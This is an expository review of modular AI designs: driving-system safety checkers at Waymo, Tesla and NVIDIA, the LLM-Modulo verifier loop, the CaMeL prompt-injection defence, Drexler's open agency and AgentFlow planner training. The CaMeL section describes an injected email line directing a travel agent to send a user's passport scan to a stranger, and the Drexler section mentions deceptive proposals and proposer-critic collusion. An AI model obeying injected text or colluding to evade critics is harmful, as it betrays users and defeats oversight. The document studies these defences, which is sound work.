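*A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports that a Model 3 killed an 82-year-old man in Buena Vista, New Jersey. Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was on, but the record doesn't show whether it was FSD or Autopilot, a different Tesla product. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes in redacted federal records, with the same uncertainty about which system was on.

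These cases are not enough to determine whether the learned system stops less reliably than the code it replaced. The first recall covered 53,822 cars and the 2025 investigation covers more than 50 times as many, so the number of reports could rise even if each car drove better. A fair comparison needs the miles driven with FSD engaged and the number of violations for each version. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the mileage and for the software version in each incident. The documents establish that serious violations have occurred with the learned system engaged, but people outside Tesla can't yet tell what caused them or whether later versions fixed them.

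### Learned planners with a separate checker

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, combines Karpathy's joint training with a separate check. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company trains its driving model end to end, but the model also produces an explicit description of the scene, with objects, their attributes and the road layout. A separate layer in the car checks the model's proposed paths. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer tests every path against physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Engineers can add a rule about stop signs to such a layer without retraining the planner.

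Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, defended the approach in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) by pointing out that even the best AI models still hallucinate. But Waymo's checker is itself "AI-based", so unlike a sound verifier, it can't guarantee that every plan it accepts follows its rules. It may also miss the same things as the planner, because the part of the model that generates paths also generates signals for checking them. If that part misses a stop sign, the checker may accept a path that runs it.

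A similar doubt applies to the Critic, a model that reviews Waymo's drives afterwards. Waymo says that without the Critic, the Driver would risk "grading its own homework", but Waymo builds both from the same foundation model. Its two accounts include no results for the car with the checking layer switched off, so they don't show how much the layer contributes.

Waymo has also had trouble stopping its cars from passing stopped school buses that have their red lights flashing or stop arms extended. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo said it had updated all affected cars by November 17, 2025, and filed a formal recall that December, according to Anews' *US safety regulator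 opens probe following reports of burn injuries* (2026). Most of the incidents that NHTSA identified happened after the update. In November 2026 the agency opened a review of 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the remedy had been adequate and why the violations continued.

Waymo says it has improved the behaviour and has received no citations since March 2026. The cause is not public. The planner may have misjudged what to do, the car may have misread the bus, or the checker may have had no suitable rule. Whatever the cause, having a separate checking layer did not guarantee that the fault could be fixed cleanly. A Waymo taxi also has no driver to step in when the software fails.

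Chipmaker NVIDIA describes a design that separates learned and classical software more sharply. In its announcement of the software's debut in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA says that an end-to-end system handles the core driving while a "parallel classical safety stack" adds redundancy and guardrails. NVIDIA's product page says the safety-certified stack has its own perception and planning, so it might still detect a stop sign that the learned system misses. The car also needs some way to choose between the two when they disagree. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lists a "policy and safety evaluator" among the components. These are a supplier's descriptions of its own product, not test results.

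### Situations nobody wrote a rule for

Supporters of learned driving reply that written rules fail in situations programmers didn't foresee. Waymo and NVIDIA largely agree, which is why both let a learned model do most of the driving. Waymo says the industry's early collections of specialised modules became "modular spaghetti" that nobody could maintain at scale, and it now prefers data to "brittle human priors". NVIDIA relies on its learned model for rare and complex situations. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead with clear lanes beside it. A rule about obstacles would let the car pass, but a model with broader knowledge can suggest turning around.

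A checker with fixed rules can also block the right action. If a police officer at a crash scene waves a car through a red light, a rule against crossing on red would still stop the car. Engineers could add an exception for police officers, but the checker would then need a learned model to distinguish an officer's signal from a pedestrian's wave. Several of Tesla's seven conditions had the same weakness because they depended on what the car had detected.

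How much this matters depends on the consequences of a wrong refusal. An unnecessary full stop at an empty junction usually delays the car by a few seconds, so a blunt written rule works well there. But a car that refuses to cross a red light when an officer is clearing a path for an ambulance can do real harm.

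## LLM-Modulo and CaMeL: agents with one hardened part

The checker in a Waymo car is partly learned, so it can miss the same stop sign as the planner. Two designs for language-model agents use ordinary code for the checks instead. LLM-Modulo tests every plan that a language model proposes and releases only those that pass. CaMeL defends against attackers by setting the plan before the agent reads any data they could have tampered with, then using an interpreter to limit how that data may be used. Both designs rely for assurance on a part that the operator can read, test and replace, rather than trying to make the language model itself reliable.

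### The LLM-Modulo loop

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argued that language models can neither plan reliably nor check plans, but are good at guessing what a solution might look like. Their framework lets the model guess and leaves the judging to outside critics. Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, built it for travel and scheduling tasks. Their loop has seven steps:

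1. A prompt generator combines the request, the required output format and one or more worked examples.
2. The language model returns a candidate plan.
3. A format critic checks that software can parse the plan.
4. If it can, constraint critics test the plan against the rules, such as the budget.
5. Any critic that objects reports the problem to a metacontroller, the code that manages the loop.
6. The metacontroller puts the objections into a new prompt, along with the original request and the rejected plan, and the model tries again.
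7. Once every critic accepts, the system releases the plan.

The loop runs for at most ten rounds. In one example, a traveller wanted three days in Myrtle Beach for at most $1,400. GPT-4o-mini picked a room with a minimum stay longer than the trip, and a breakfast that wasn't in the supplied data. The critics reported both errors, and the metacontroller prompted the model for a corrected plan.

Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish hard critics, which test correctness, from soft critics, which can be other language models and judge things like style or the user's preferences. The hard critics must be sound, meaning they never accept a plan that breaks the rules they were given. People help write the rules once for each kind of task and help clarify each request, but they take no part in the rounds of planning and criticism. Correcting plans by hand in every round would take too much time,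 and a person who keeps prompting may unknowingly steer the model to the answer.

### Why the proposer can be wrong

The guarantee follows in two lines. Let R be the written rules and V a verifier that accepts or rejects a plan p. V is sound if, for every possible plan,

V(p) = accept ⇒ p satisfies R

The loop releases p only when V(p) = accept, so every released plan satisfies R. This holds whether p came from a strong model, a weak model, a random generator or an attacker. The operator can therefore replace the language model without retesting this property, which was not true of the captioning and road-scene systems described earlier.

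A sound verifier also limits co-adaptation. Every plan it accepts follows its rules, so a planner trained against it can exploit only gaps in those rules.

Soundness doesn't guarantee a plan, because the loop ends without an answer if the model never proposes a valid one. In *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024) applied the loop to 180 requests from TravelPlanner, the benchmark described earlier. With GPT-4-Turbo as the proposer, the share of plans that met every rule rose from 4.4% to 20.6%. Yet the benchmark counted a delivered plan for all 180 requests, so the scoring evidently included final attempts that the critics had rejected. An operator who wants the guarantee must have the loop return nothing when it runs out of rounds.

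### Correct only by the written rules

Planning researchers often describe a task in PDDL, a formal language for specifying the objects, the possible actions, and each action's conditions and effects. A program called VAL can then check a plan by following it step by step. If a PDDL file lets a truck drive between any two connected cities but leaves out fuel, VAL will accept a delivery plan for a truck with an empty tank, even though the plan would fail in practice.

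In one of the scheduling tests, the aim is to meet as many friends as possible in a day, but the critics check only for format errors and conflicts of time and place. A schedule that meets three friends when five were available would pass.

Removing critics weakens the guarantee in the same way. In the travel study, Gundawar and colleagues ran GPT-3.5-Turbo with different sets of critics. Its plans met every rule of the benchmark 5% of the time with all the critics, 2.8% with only the common-sense critics, 1.6% with only the critics for hard constraints such as the budget, and 1.1% with only the format critics. These percentages represent between two and nine plans out of 180, so the differences are rough. The rates fall because a loop with fewer critics stops sooner and accepts plans that the missing critics would have sent back.

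The hard part for an operator is writing the rules. Both studies by Gundawar's group used the benchmark's own scoring code as critics, so the agent had access during the test to the same rules that later graded it. Few operators have such a complete list. The researchers also asked GPT-4-Turbo to write the critics, and its code needed only small repairs to match the existing versions, but they had those versions to compare it with. On one benchmark cited by Dantas and colleagues, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into PDDL had the right meaning. Models usually get the syntax right, so a mistranslated rule doesn't cause an error message, and the verifier enforces the wrong rule on every plan.

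### Exchanging the proposer

The second study by Gundawar's group comes close to a pure swap because it kept the same critics while testing three language models as the proposer. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved in a single attempt and with up to ten rounds of LLM-Modulo.

| Proposer | TravelPlanner | Trip planning | Meeting planning | Calendar scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
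| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8 → 15.0 | 6.2 → 12.1 | 32.8 → 51.9 | 36.9 → 61.6 |
| GPT-4o | 8.3 → 23.9 | 3.4 → 40.0 | 49.1 → 59.8 | 56.1 → 83.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4 → 25.0 | 39.4 → 47.0 | 57.1 → 69.5 | 72.9 → 88.8 |

Every model did better with the critics on every task, and the models could be swapped without retraining or adjusting anything. The modular design therefore worked as promised, at least for correctness.

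The size of the gain was much less predictable. In trip planning, GPT-4o had the lowest score of the three models when working alone but gained more than 36 points in the loop, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet started far ahead and gained fewer than eight. An operator choosing a proposer by standalone score would have rejected GPT-4o as worse than the smaller model in its family, so it is better to test each candidate inside the loop.

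The effect of changing the metacontroller also depends on the proposer. The researchers tried deleting hotels from the next prompt once the critics had permanently ruled them out, for example because the minimum stay was longer than the trip. This raised GPT-4o's score on TravelPlanner from 21.1% to 36.1%, but GPT-4o-mini's only from 12.2% to 12.7%. A sound verifier keeps the agent's output correct, but everything else about the agent can still depend on how its parts interact.

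### External checking against self-checking

A language model that could check its own plans would not need a separately written verifier. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 could do this, using 100 problems of each of four kinds. In Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it must colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. In Blocksworld, it must rearrange stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with the names of the actions and conditions disguised.

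GPT-4 proposed solutions in every version of the test. The verifier was either GPT-4 with a different prompt or ordinary code that is sound for the task. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. In the last column, GPT-4 received no feedback and answered the same question up to 15 times, until the code accepted an answer.

| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Code reports the first error | Code, no feedback |
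|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 |

Self-checking made GPT-4 worse at three of the four tasks, mainly because it rejected correct answers. In a separate test of its verdicts, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. In the self-checking loop, the model has to replace each rejected answer, often with a worse one, until time runs out. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023) had already reported that GPT-4 produced worse plans with its own critique than with a sound external verifier.

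A verifier's accuracy can hide this problem. GPT-4 gave the right verdict on 79.6% of Mystery Blocksworld plans, but 397 of the 500 plans were bad, so a program that rejected every plan would have scored 79.4%. In graph colouring, GPT-4 scored 72.4%, while rejecting everything would have scored 76.4%. An operator comparing two verifiers therefore has to count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately.

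The last column of the table is also evidence of how much a critic adds to a verifier. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from making enough guesses and having a sound verifier, and that the content of the feedback matters little. Their numbers fit that conclusion fairly well for three of the tasks, but not for Blocksworld, where the model solved 60% of the problems when the code reported only that an answer was wrong and 87% when it identified the first error.

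More guesses also help less than simple arithmetic suggests. If each attempt had the same independent chance s of being right, the chance of at least one right answer in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

For Game of 24, with s = 0.05, the formula gives 54% for k = 15 attempts and 72% for k = 25. GPT-4 reached 28% and 42%, probably because the puzzles differ in difficulty. The model solves some after a few tries and would almost never solve others.

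Sound code can't check every kind of plan. Hariharan and colleagues, whose four judges appeared earlier, also tried a rule-based checker on household task plans. It caught only 22% of the faulty steps, against 68% to 80% for the language models in a single pass. Nobody has a complete set of rules for deciding whether a step in making breakfast is pointless. For such judgements, a learned verifier may be the best option available. The operator can still swap it for another, but its acceptance of a plan doesn't guarantee that the plan is correct.

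### How frontier models plan now

Apart from the four judges that Hariharan and colleagues tested, the language models above date from 2023 and 2024. At that time, Kambhampati and colleagues reported that only about 12% of the plans GPT-4 produced without help on a set of formal planning problems ran without errors and reached the goal. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL, the success rate reached 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in Logistics, a package-delivery problem. It reached only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld, because the model rarely produced a plausible plan for VAL to accept.

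Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave newer models much harder problems. Earlier tests used Blocksworld problems with at most five blocks, while these had up to 477. The researchers generated 360 new tasks in eight domains and compared the models with classical planners, which are programs that search systematically for a plan. The models could not use any tools. The results, which the paper has since extended to models from 2026, look like this:

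| System | Tasks solved, normal names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner tested | 234 | 234 |

These results refute the claim that language models can't plan. Replacing every name with a random string used to be enough to make a model fail, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks after the change. Its reasoning shows that it sometimes recognised a familiar puzzle despite the random names, which may have helped, but its score also fell by only a handful of tasks in the four domains it never recognised.

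A stronger proposer makes the LLM-Modulo loop succeed more often and in fewer rounds, but the loop still needs a verifier. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks, and its plans aren't guaranteed to be valid. Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through VAL and discarded those that failed.

A sound verifier also makes it safe to combine proposers. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 tasks in the Childsnack domain, compared with 23 for the classical planner Scorpion Maidu, but only 16 in Rovers, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31. An operator who ran both and kept any plan that VAL accepted would have solved at least 279 of the 360 tasks, more than either system alone. Trying the classical planner first would be cheaper, because it runs on a single processor core and often finishes in seconds, whereas the language models need large clusters of specialised chips and orders of magnitude more energy.

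Stechly's experiments on self-checking are also dated. A model that can plan may also be better at recognising a good plan, and developers now train models to check their own work, as DeepSeek did for mathematical proofs with DeepSeekMath-V2. Such training can lower a verifier's error rate but doesn't make it sound, so a new version of the model would still need new tests.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

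LLM-Modulo deals with a proposer that makes bad guesses. An agent that reads emails and web pages is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read, and the model follows them as though the user had written them.

Suppose a user asks her AI travel agent to book the hotel that her sister Ana recommended by email and to send Ana the confirmation. Someone has broken into Ana's account and added a line to the email telling the agent to send the user's passport scan to a stranger. A ReAct agent chooses its next action from input that includes this line, so it may well follow the instruction.

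Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) proposed a defence in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Their system, CaMeL, divides the work between two language models and a piece of ordinary software:

- The privileged model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of the data. It writes the whole plan as a short program.
- The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and extracts what the program asks for, such as the name of a hotel. It can't call any tools.
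- The interpreter runs the program. It labels every value with its source and with who may see it, and it checks a security policy before each tool call.

In the example, the program has four steps: find Ana's latest email, have the quarantined model extract the hotel's name, book that hotel, and send the confirmation to Ana. The attacker's line never reaches the privileged model. The quarantined model reads it and may be fooled, but it can only return a wrong name. The program has no step that sends a passport scan, and text in an email can't add one.

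Even with the two models separated, an attacker can still tamper with the values that flow through the program. If the email names an overpriced hotel that the attacker owns, the program will try to book it. To guard against this, the interpreter labels the name as coming from an email, so a policy can require the user's approval before the agent pays for anything named in an email. A policy can also forbid sending a document to anyone its label doesn't list as a permitted reader.

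### The guarantee and its price

CaMeL's guarantee has the same form as LLM-Modulo's. Untrusted data can't change which steps the program contains, and a value can't go anywhere the policies forbid, even if the attacker fully controls what the quarantined model returns. The guarantee depends on the interpreter working correctly and on the policies covering the harm in question, just as the guarantee for a verified plan depends on the rules used to check it.

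CaMeL does not prevent some attacks. If a user asks for a summary of a web page, an attacker who wrote the page can still make the summary false. An attacker might also learn private information from the program's visible behaviour. If the agent fetches a web page only when a private document contains a certain word, the page's owner can tell from the visit that the document contains that word.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The agent completed 77% of the tasks with CaMeL and 84% without any defence, so the guarantee reduced the number of completed tasks by about a twelfth. The first version of the paper reported 67% for CaMeL.

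CaMeL's loss in completed tasks is small compared with that of the action-blocking safeguard that Dantas and colleagues described, under which agents in most settings rarely finished a task both safely and correctly. The two results come from different benchmarks and count different things, so the comparison isn't a fair one. The difference in design may still matter, because a filter that blocks single actions leaves a misled planner free to look for another route, while CaMeL keeps the misleading text from ever reaching the planner.

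### What replanning gives up

CaMeL works only if planning is a separate step. Let q be the user's request, o₁, o₂ and so on the results of the agent's actions, and π the language model. A ReAct agent chooses its action at step t by

aₜ = π(q, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁)

Every earlier result is part of the input. A single poisoned result can therefore influence every later choice, including which tool to call and whom to write to. In CaMeL, the model first writes a program P from the request alone, and the interpreter I then carries it out:

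P = π(q), aₜ = I(P, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁)

The results still supply values and can determine which of P's existing branches run, but they can't add a branch. If the privileged model read each result and revised the plan, the second formula would become the first again, and the guarantee would be lost however good the interpreter was.

The two roles are separated by what each model call is allowed to read, so an operator can use the same model for both. The operator can also use a cheap model for the quarantined role and a strong one for planning, and can replace either without changing the interpreter. But the operator can't impose this separation inside a model that reads and plans in one continuous stream. Such a model may also be worse at planning separately from reading. Developers increasingly train models to act, look at the result and act again, and models trained this way get little practice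 in writing a complete program for data they haven't seen.

Planning ahead works poorly when the right steps depend on data the agent has yet to read. CaMeL's defence, by design, doesn't work for a request to "do whatever Ana asks in her email", because the steps aren't in the request. If a hotel is full, a ReAct agent reads the message and looks for another hotel nearby. The travel system of Choi and colleagues also adapts when a trip proves impossible. CaMeL's program looks for another hotel only if the privileged model planned for that case. An operator has to judge for each job whether the agent will face more attacks or more unexpected events.

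### A fixed solver below faulty models

In both designs, the hardened part should keep working when the learned parts go wrong. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) tested this with an agent that contains no language model and divides money among ten assets in a simulated market. One model estimates whether the market is rising, stagnant or in crisis. A controller adjusts settings such as how much risk to take, and a generator draws 512 scenarios of what might happen next. A gate accepts or rejects the scenarios. Finally, a fixed solver chooses the allocation, which must not put more than 25% into any asset or change too much from one month to the next.

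The limits don't depend on anything the learned parts produce. A bad forecast can lead the solver to a poor allocation, but only one within the limits. In three attacks, Alzahrani scrambled the controller's settings, reversed the market estimate, and installed a hostile controller designed to trade as much as possible. Every allocation in all three passed the check against the limits.

The agent's code trims and rescales the solver's answer before using it, and rescaling could in principle push an asset at exactly 25% slightly above that limit. Alzahrani therefore claims only that the allocations in these runs, five for each attack, obeyed the limits, not that the limits are guaranteed. The tests also did not include an attack on the code that holds the limits.

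Obeying the limits is also weak evidence that the decisions were good. The agent's Sharpe ratio (average return divided by volatility) was 0.56, while a policy that knew the true state of the market could reach 1.06 under the same limits. To find the cause, Alzahrani replaced one part at a time with a perfect version. Feeding the true market state into the generator made no detectable difference, but bypassing the generator with clean historical data raised the ratio from 0.47 to 1.14 in that set of runs. The generator had been losing most of the information it received, so a better market model upstream would not have helped. An operator whose agent has separate parts can run this kind of test to learn which part to replace next.

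Switching off the gate was the most troubling attack for anyone who relies on a verifier, because an operator who watched only the results would not have noticed it. The allocations stayed within the limits, and the largest loss from a peak, 9.9%, was lower than under any of the other attacks. One precaution, for this agent or for an LLM-Modulo loop, is to occasionally submit a case that the check must reject.

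### Drexler's open agency

Eric Drexler made the general case for dividing an AI system in this way in *The Open Agency Model* (2023). He argues that people who want AI to handle large, consequential tasks should organise it more like an institution. In his model, several AI systems compete to propose plans, and others criticise the proposals and estimate their effects. People choose among the plans, and further systems carry out the chosen one in limited steps while others monitor the work. Much of the writing on AI risk instead describes a single powerful agent that forms and carries out its own plans.

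Drexler argues that safety then doesn't depend on any single system being trustworthy. A flawed or deceptive proposal has to get past critics that have a different task and gain nothing from its success. Proposers and critics would have to collude to defeat the arrangement, and Drexler thinks operators can make this difficult by using diverse systems and controlling what passes between them. Operators can also replace a poorly performing component without rebuilding the rest.

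LLM-Modulo is a small, strict version of this idea, with code in place of the critics. CaMeL also focuses on controlling what passes between the parts. Drexler's proposal is also meant to cover large questions of policy or engineering, for which nobody can write a sound verifier. For those questions, it depends on the critics making different mistakes from the proposers. That is doubtful if every role runs on the same model, or on models trained on much the same data. The three voting classifiers described earlier show how quickly shared errors cancel the benefit of a vote.

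The LLM-Modulo experiments give some measure of how much it helps to generate several solutions and choose among them. When Gundawar's group asked GPT-4o-mini for several solutions at each step of calendar scheduling and used code to choose one, the success rate after ten rounds was 87.4%, up from 61.6% with single proposals and close to the 88.8% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached with single proposals. Stechly and colleagues also tested selection without a verifier, taking the most common of 15 GPT-4 answers. This solved 42% of Blocksworld problems, compared with 40% for a single attempt and 68% when sound code chose from 15 answers.

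Competing roles also require more model calls, which is one argument for merging them, as Chain-of-Agents does by distilling several roles into one model. An operator who merges them gets a cheaper agent and can still put a sound verifier after it, because the verifier needs only the finished plan. A defence like CaMeL is harder to add later because it has to come between the planning and the reading.

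## AgentFlow: a trained planner among frozen modules

LLM-Modulo and CaMeL use their language models as supplied and add code around them. *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentFlow, an agent with a planner, an executor, a verifier and a generator. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained only the planner, while the whole agent was running, and kept the other three modules frozen, meaning that their weights did not change. An operator can still separate the modules of such an agent, but the planner may have come to depend on the modules it trained with.

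### One turn of the agent

All four modules run on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba with about 7 billion weights. They differ in their prompts, and they share a memory, which is a structured record of the run so far. The agent has five tools: Google search, Wikipedia search, a reader for single web pages, a Python coder, and Qwen itself for general questions. A turn goes like this:

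1. The planner reads the question q, the tool descriptions K and the memory Mᵗ. Its action aᵗ names a sub-goal and one tool, and supplies the information the tool needs.
2. The executor writes the command and runs the tool, which returns a result eᵗ.
3. The verifier judges whether the result is valid and whether the memory now holds enough to answer the question. Its verdict vᵗ is 0 for "continue" or 1 for "stop".
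4. After a 0, ordinary code adds the turn to the memory and the planner acts again. After a 1, the generator writes the final answer.

The verifier is also a critic. Its prompt includes an instruction to name any missing information and suggest a tool that could find it, and the code stores these comments in the memory for later turns.

The verifier is far from sound. In one run with the untrained planner, the task was to make 24 from the numbers 1, 1, 6 and 9. The agent proposed (6 × 9) − ((1 + 1) × 15), which equals 24 but uses a 15 that wasn't among the numbers. The verifier ended the run, and the agent gave this as its answer.

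### One reward for every turn

In an agent that takes several turns, it is hard to tell which turn deserves credit for a correct answer, so Li and colleagues give every turn in a run the same reward. The reward is 1 if GPT-4o judges that the final answer matches the known correct one, and 0 otherwise.

The training method, Flow-GRPO, then compares each run with others on the same question. The agent attempts each question eight times, and run i gets the advantage

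Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R₈)) / std(R₁, …, R₈)

where Rᵢ is the run's reward and std is the standard deviation. Suppose two of the eight runs succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so each successful run gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 and each failed run gets −0.58. If six runs succeed, a success is worth only 0.58 and a failure costs 1.73. If all eight runs succeed or all eight fail, there is no difference to learn from.

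Training makes each planner action more likely if its run has a positive advantage and less likely if the advantage is negative. A cap on each update and a penalty for moving far from the original model keep the changes small.

A useless or mistaken turn in a successful run also gets the 1.73. Over many runs this should roughly cancel out, because useless turns occur in failed runs too, but an error that often accompanies correct answers can persist through training. In one of the paper's examples, the question was how long a near-light-speed journey would take from an astronaut's point of view. The Python tool multiplied where it should have divided and returned about 324 million years. The verifier accepted this, and the generator still picked the correct answer, 81 years, from four options. If this had been a training run, every planner action in it would have earned the full reward.

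### Four planners compared

To find out how much the planner matters, Li and colleagues kept the other three modules fixed and tried four planners. They tested each planner on six benchmarks: Bamboogle and 2Wiki (multi-step factual questions), the text tasks from GAIA (an assistant benchmark), AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 (mathematics competitions), and Game of 24. Scores are percentages of correct answers, averaged over three trials.

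| Planner | Training | Game of 24 | Average of all six | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 31.0 | 38.5 | – |
| GPT-4o | None | 42.0 | 44.3 | +5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Imitation of GPT-4o's runs | 7.0 | 19.5 | −19.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-GRPO inside AgentFlow | 53.0 | 55.7 | +17.2 |

The second row shows a swap that an operator might make. GPT-4o (roughly 200 billion weights, according to the paper) took over the planning without any retraining, and the agent improved by 5.8 points. Training the small planner in place added almost three times as much. It raised the score on every benchmark, with gains ranging from 11.2 points on Bamboogle to 23.3 on AIME. AIME has only 30 problems, so its gain amounts to seven more correct answers.

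Training also changed which tools the planner chose. On a set of medical exam questions, Google searches fell from 66.2% of its tool calls to 10.9%, while Wikipedia searches rose from none to 59.8%.

### Does co-adaptation explain the gap?

Li and colleagues argue that GPT-4o added so little because a static planner can't co-adapt with the rest of the agent. Their formula for the probability of a whole run shows why training could produce co-adaptation:

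p(run) = [∏ₜ π_θ(aᵗ | q, K, Mᵗ) · E(eᵗ | aᵗ, K) · V(vᵗ | q, eᵗ, Mᵗ)] · G(o | q, Mᵀ)

Here π_θ is the planner, E the executor, V the verifier and G the generator, which writes the answer o after the last turn T. Training adjusts only the planner's weights θ, but the training runs also depend on E, V and G, so the planner learns what earns a reward with these particular modules.

The planner can also learn things that would help it with any set of modules, and the experiment doesn't separate the two kinds of learning. The trained planner practised on search and mathematics questions similar to those in the benchmarks, while GPT-4o had no such practice in this agent. The trained planner may also have learned the required output format. In another Game of 24 example, the untrained planner failed to name a valid tool for six turns in a row, which would hurt it with any executor.

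The other modules may also have limited GPT-4o's score. GPT-4o's scores on the six benchmarks average about 40% when it answers by itself, and using it as the planner for three small Qwen modules and their tools raised that to only about 44%. But the trained Qwen planner reached 55.7% with the same modules, so they don't limit every planner to 44%. The trained planner had either learned to work around their weaknesses, which would be co-adaptation, or become better at using the tools in general.

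The failure of imitation training is weaker evidence for the co-adaptation account than it first appears. Li and colleagues point out that imitation rewards copying each word of GPT-4o's plans, whether or not the task succeeds, and leaves the planner unprepared when a run goes differently. This explanation is plausible, but the untrained Qwen planner and GPT-4o had not learned from live runs either, and both did much better.

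Training a planner outside the running agent has worked better in other studies than in AgentFlow. Li, Hu and Wang (2025), in *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers*, trained a planner to imitate the best of several attempts by a larger model. Their agent's accuracy on a public set of Chinese questions rose from 35.3% to 44.4%. In *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a planner trained in advance on preferences between plans gained 3.65 points on olympiad problems but scored lower on some other benchmarks. The collapse in AgentFlow may therefore be partly due to its particular data or settings.

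Li and colleagues did change parts after training in one appendix test, where they replaced the Qwen model behind two tools, the Python coder and the general question-answerer, with GPT-4o. Accuracy rose by 1 point on GAIA, 6 on AMC 2023 and 13 on HotpotQA, another set of multi-step questions. So the planner wasn't fitted so closely to weak tools that better ones lowered accuracy. But the paper gives no results for the same upgrade with the untrained planner, which might have gained more.

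### The missing verifier test

Neither the paper nor its appendices report an experiment that replaces the verifier after training. That is the test that bears most directly on swappability, and half of the basic version is already done:

| | Original verifier | New verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained planner | 38.5 | Not tested |
| Trained planner | 55.7 | Not tested |

Let a(P, V) be the agent's accuracy with planner P and verifier V. Write P₀ for the untrained planner, P* for the trained one and V′ for the new verifier. The quantity of interest is

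D = [a(P*, V′) − a(P*, V)] − [a(P₀, V′) − a(P₀, V)]

If the new verifier adds 6 points with the untrained planner but only 2 with the trained one, D is −4, and the operator gets a third of the expected benefit. Filling the two empty cells requires more runs of the agent but no training.

D could be negative even without co-adaptation, because a better planner makes fewer mistakes for any verifier to catch. The experiment needs a third planner, trained from the start with the new verifier. If that planner clearly beats P* when both work with V′, training had fitted P* to the old verifier. The experiment also needs people to label a sample of the "stop" verdicts as right or wrong for each planner, because a verifier's error rate depends on the runs it checks.

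The trained planner may depend somewhat on the verifier it was trained with. During training the agent had at most three turns, which favoured plans whose results this verifier would accept quickly. In one GAIA example, the trained planner put almost the whole question into Google and finished in one turn, while the untrained one took six and got the answer wrong. A stricter verifier that required a second source might put the planner in situations it had rarely met in training. However, the trained agent did best when Li and colleagues allowed it ten turns, so it can use more turns than it had in training.

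An operator who found a problem could retrain the planner, because Qwen's weights are public. The original training ran on eight Nvidia A100 chips, which many firms could rent.

### Against single models trained end to end

At a size of about 7 billion weights, separate modules didn't put AgentFlow at a disadvantage. For each group of tasks, the table compares its average percentage of correct answers with that of the best single model of this size trained by reinforcement learning.

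| Tasks | Best trained single model | AgentFlow, untrained | AgentFlow, trained planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions | 39.0 | 47.2 | 57.3 |
| GAIA | 19.1 | 17.2 | 33.1 |
| Mathematics | 37.0 | 31.7 | 51.5 |
| Science | 55.8 | 56.5 | 63.5 |

Before any training, AgentFlow was ahead on search questions, roughly level on science, and behind on mathematics. Training the planner put it ahead in every category.

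This doesn't prove that modules are better than a single model, because AgentFlow had five tools, while most of the single models specialised in either search or code, and each was trained on its own data. A fair test would be to train one model on the same questions as AgentFlow, with the same tools and number of runs.

The baselines' scores also depend on how they are tested. Search-R1, a single model trained to use a search engine, scored 43.2% on Bamboogle in these experiments. Zhang (2025), in *Agent-as-Tool*, measured it at 58.4% on the same benchmark, despite requiring an exact match with the reference answer where Li and colleagues used a more lenient judge. The two set-ups supplied search results to the model differently, which may account for much of the difference.

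Zhang's own agent resembles AgentFlow: a trained Qwen planner works with a frozen GPT-4o-mini that handles the searches. It beat Search-R1 by 4.8 points on Bamboogle but lost on the other three question sets, including by 10 points on HotpotQA. Training raised its scores by only 2.5 points on average, though it used just 180 questions.

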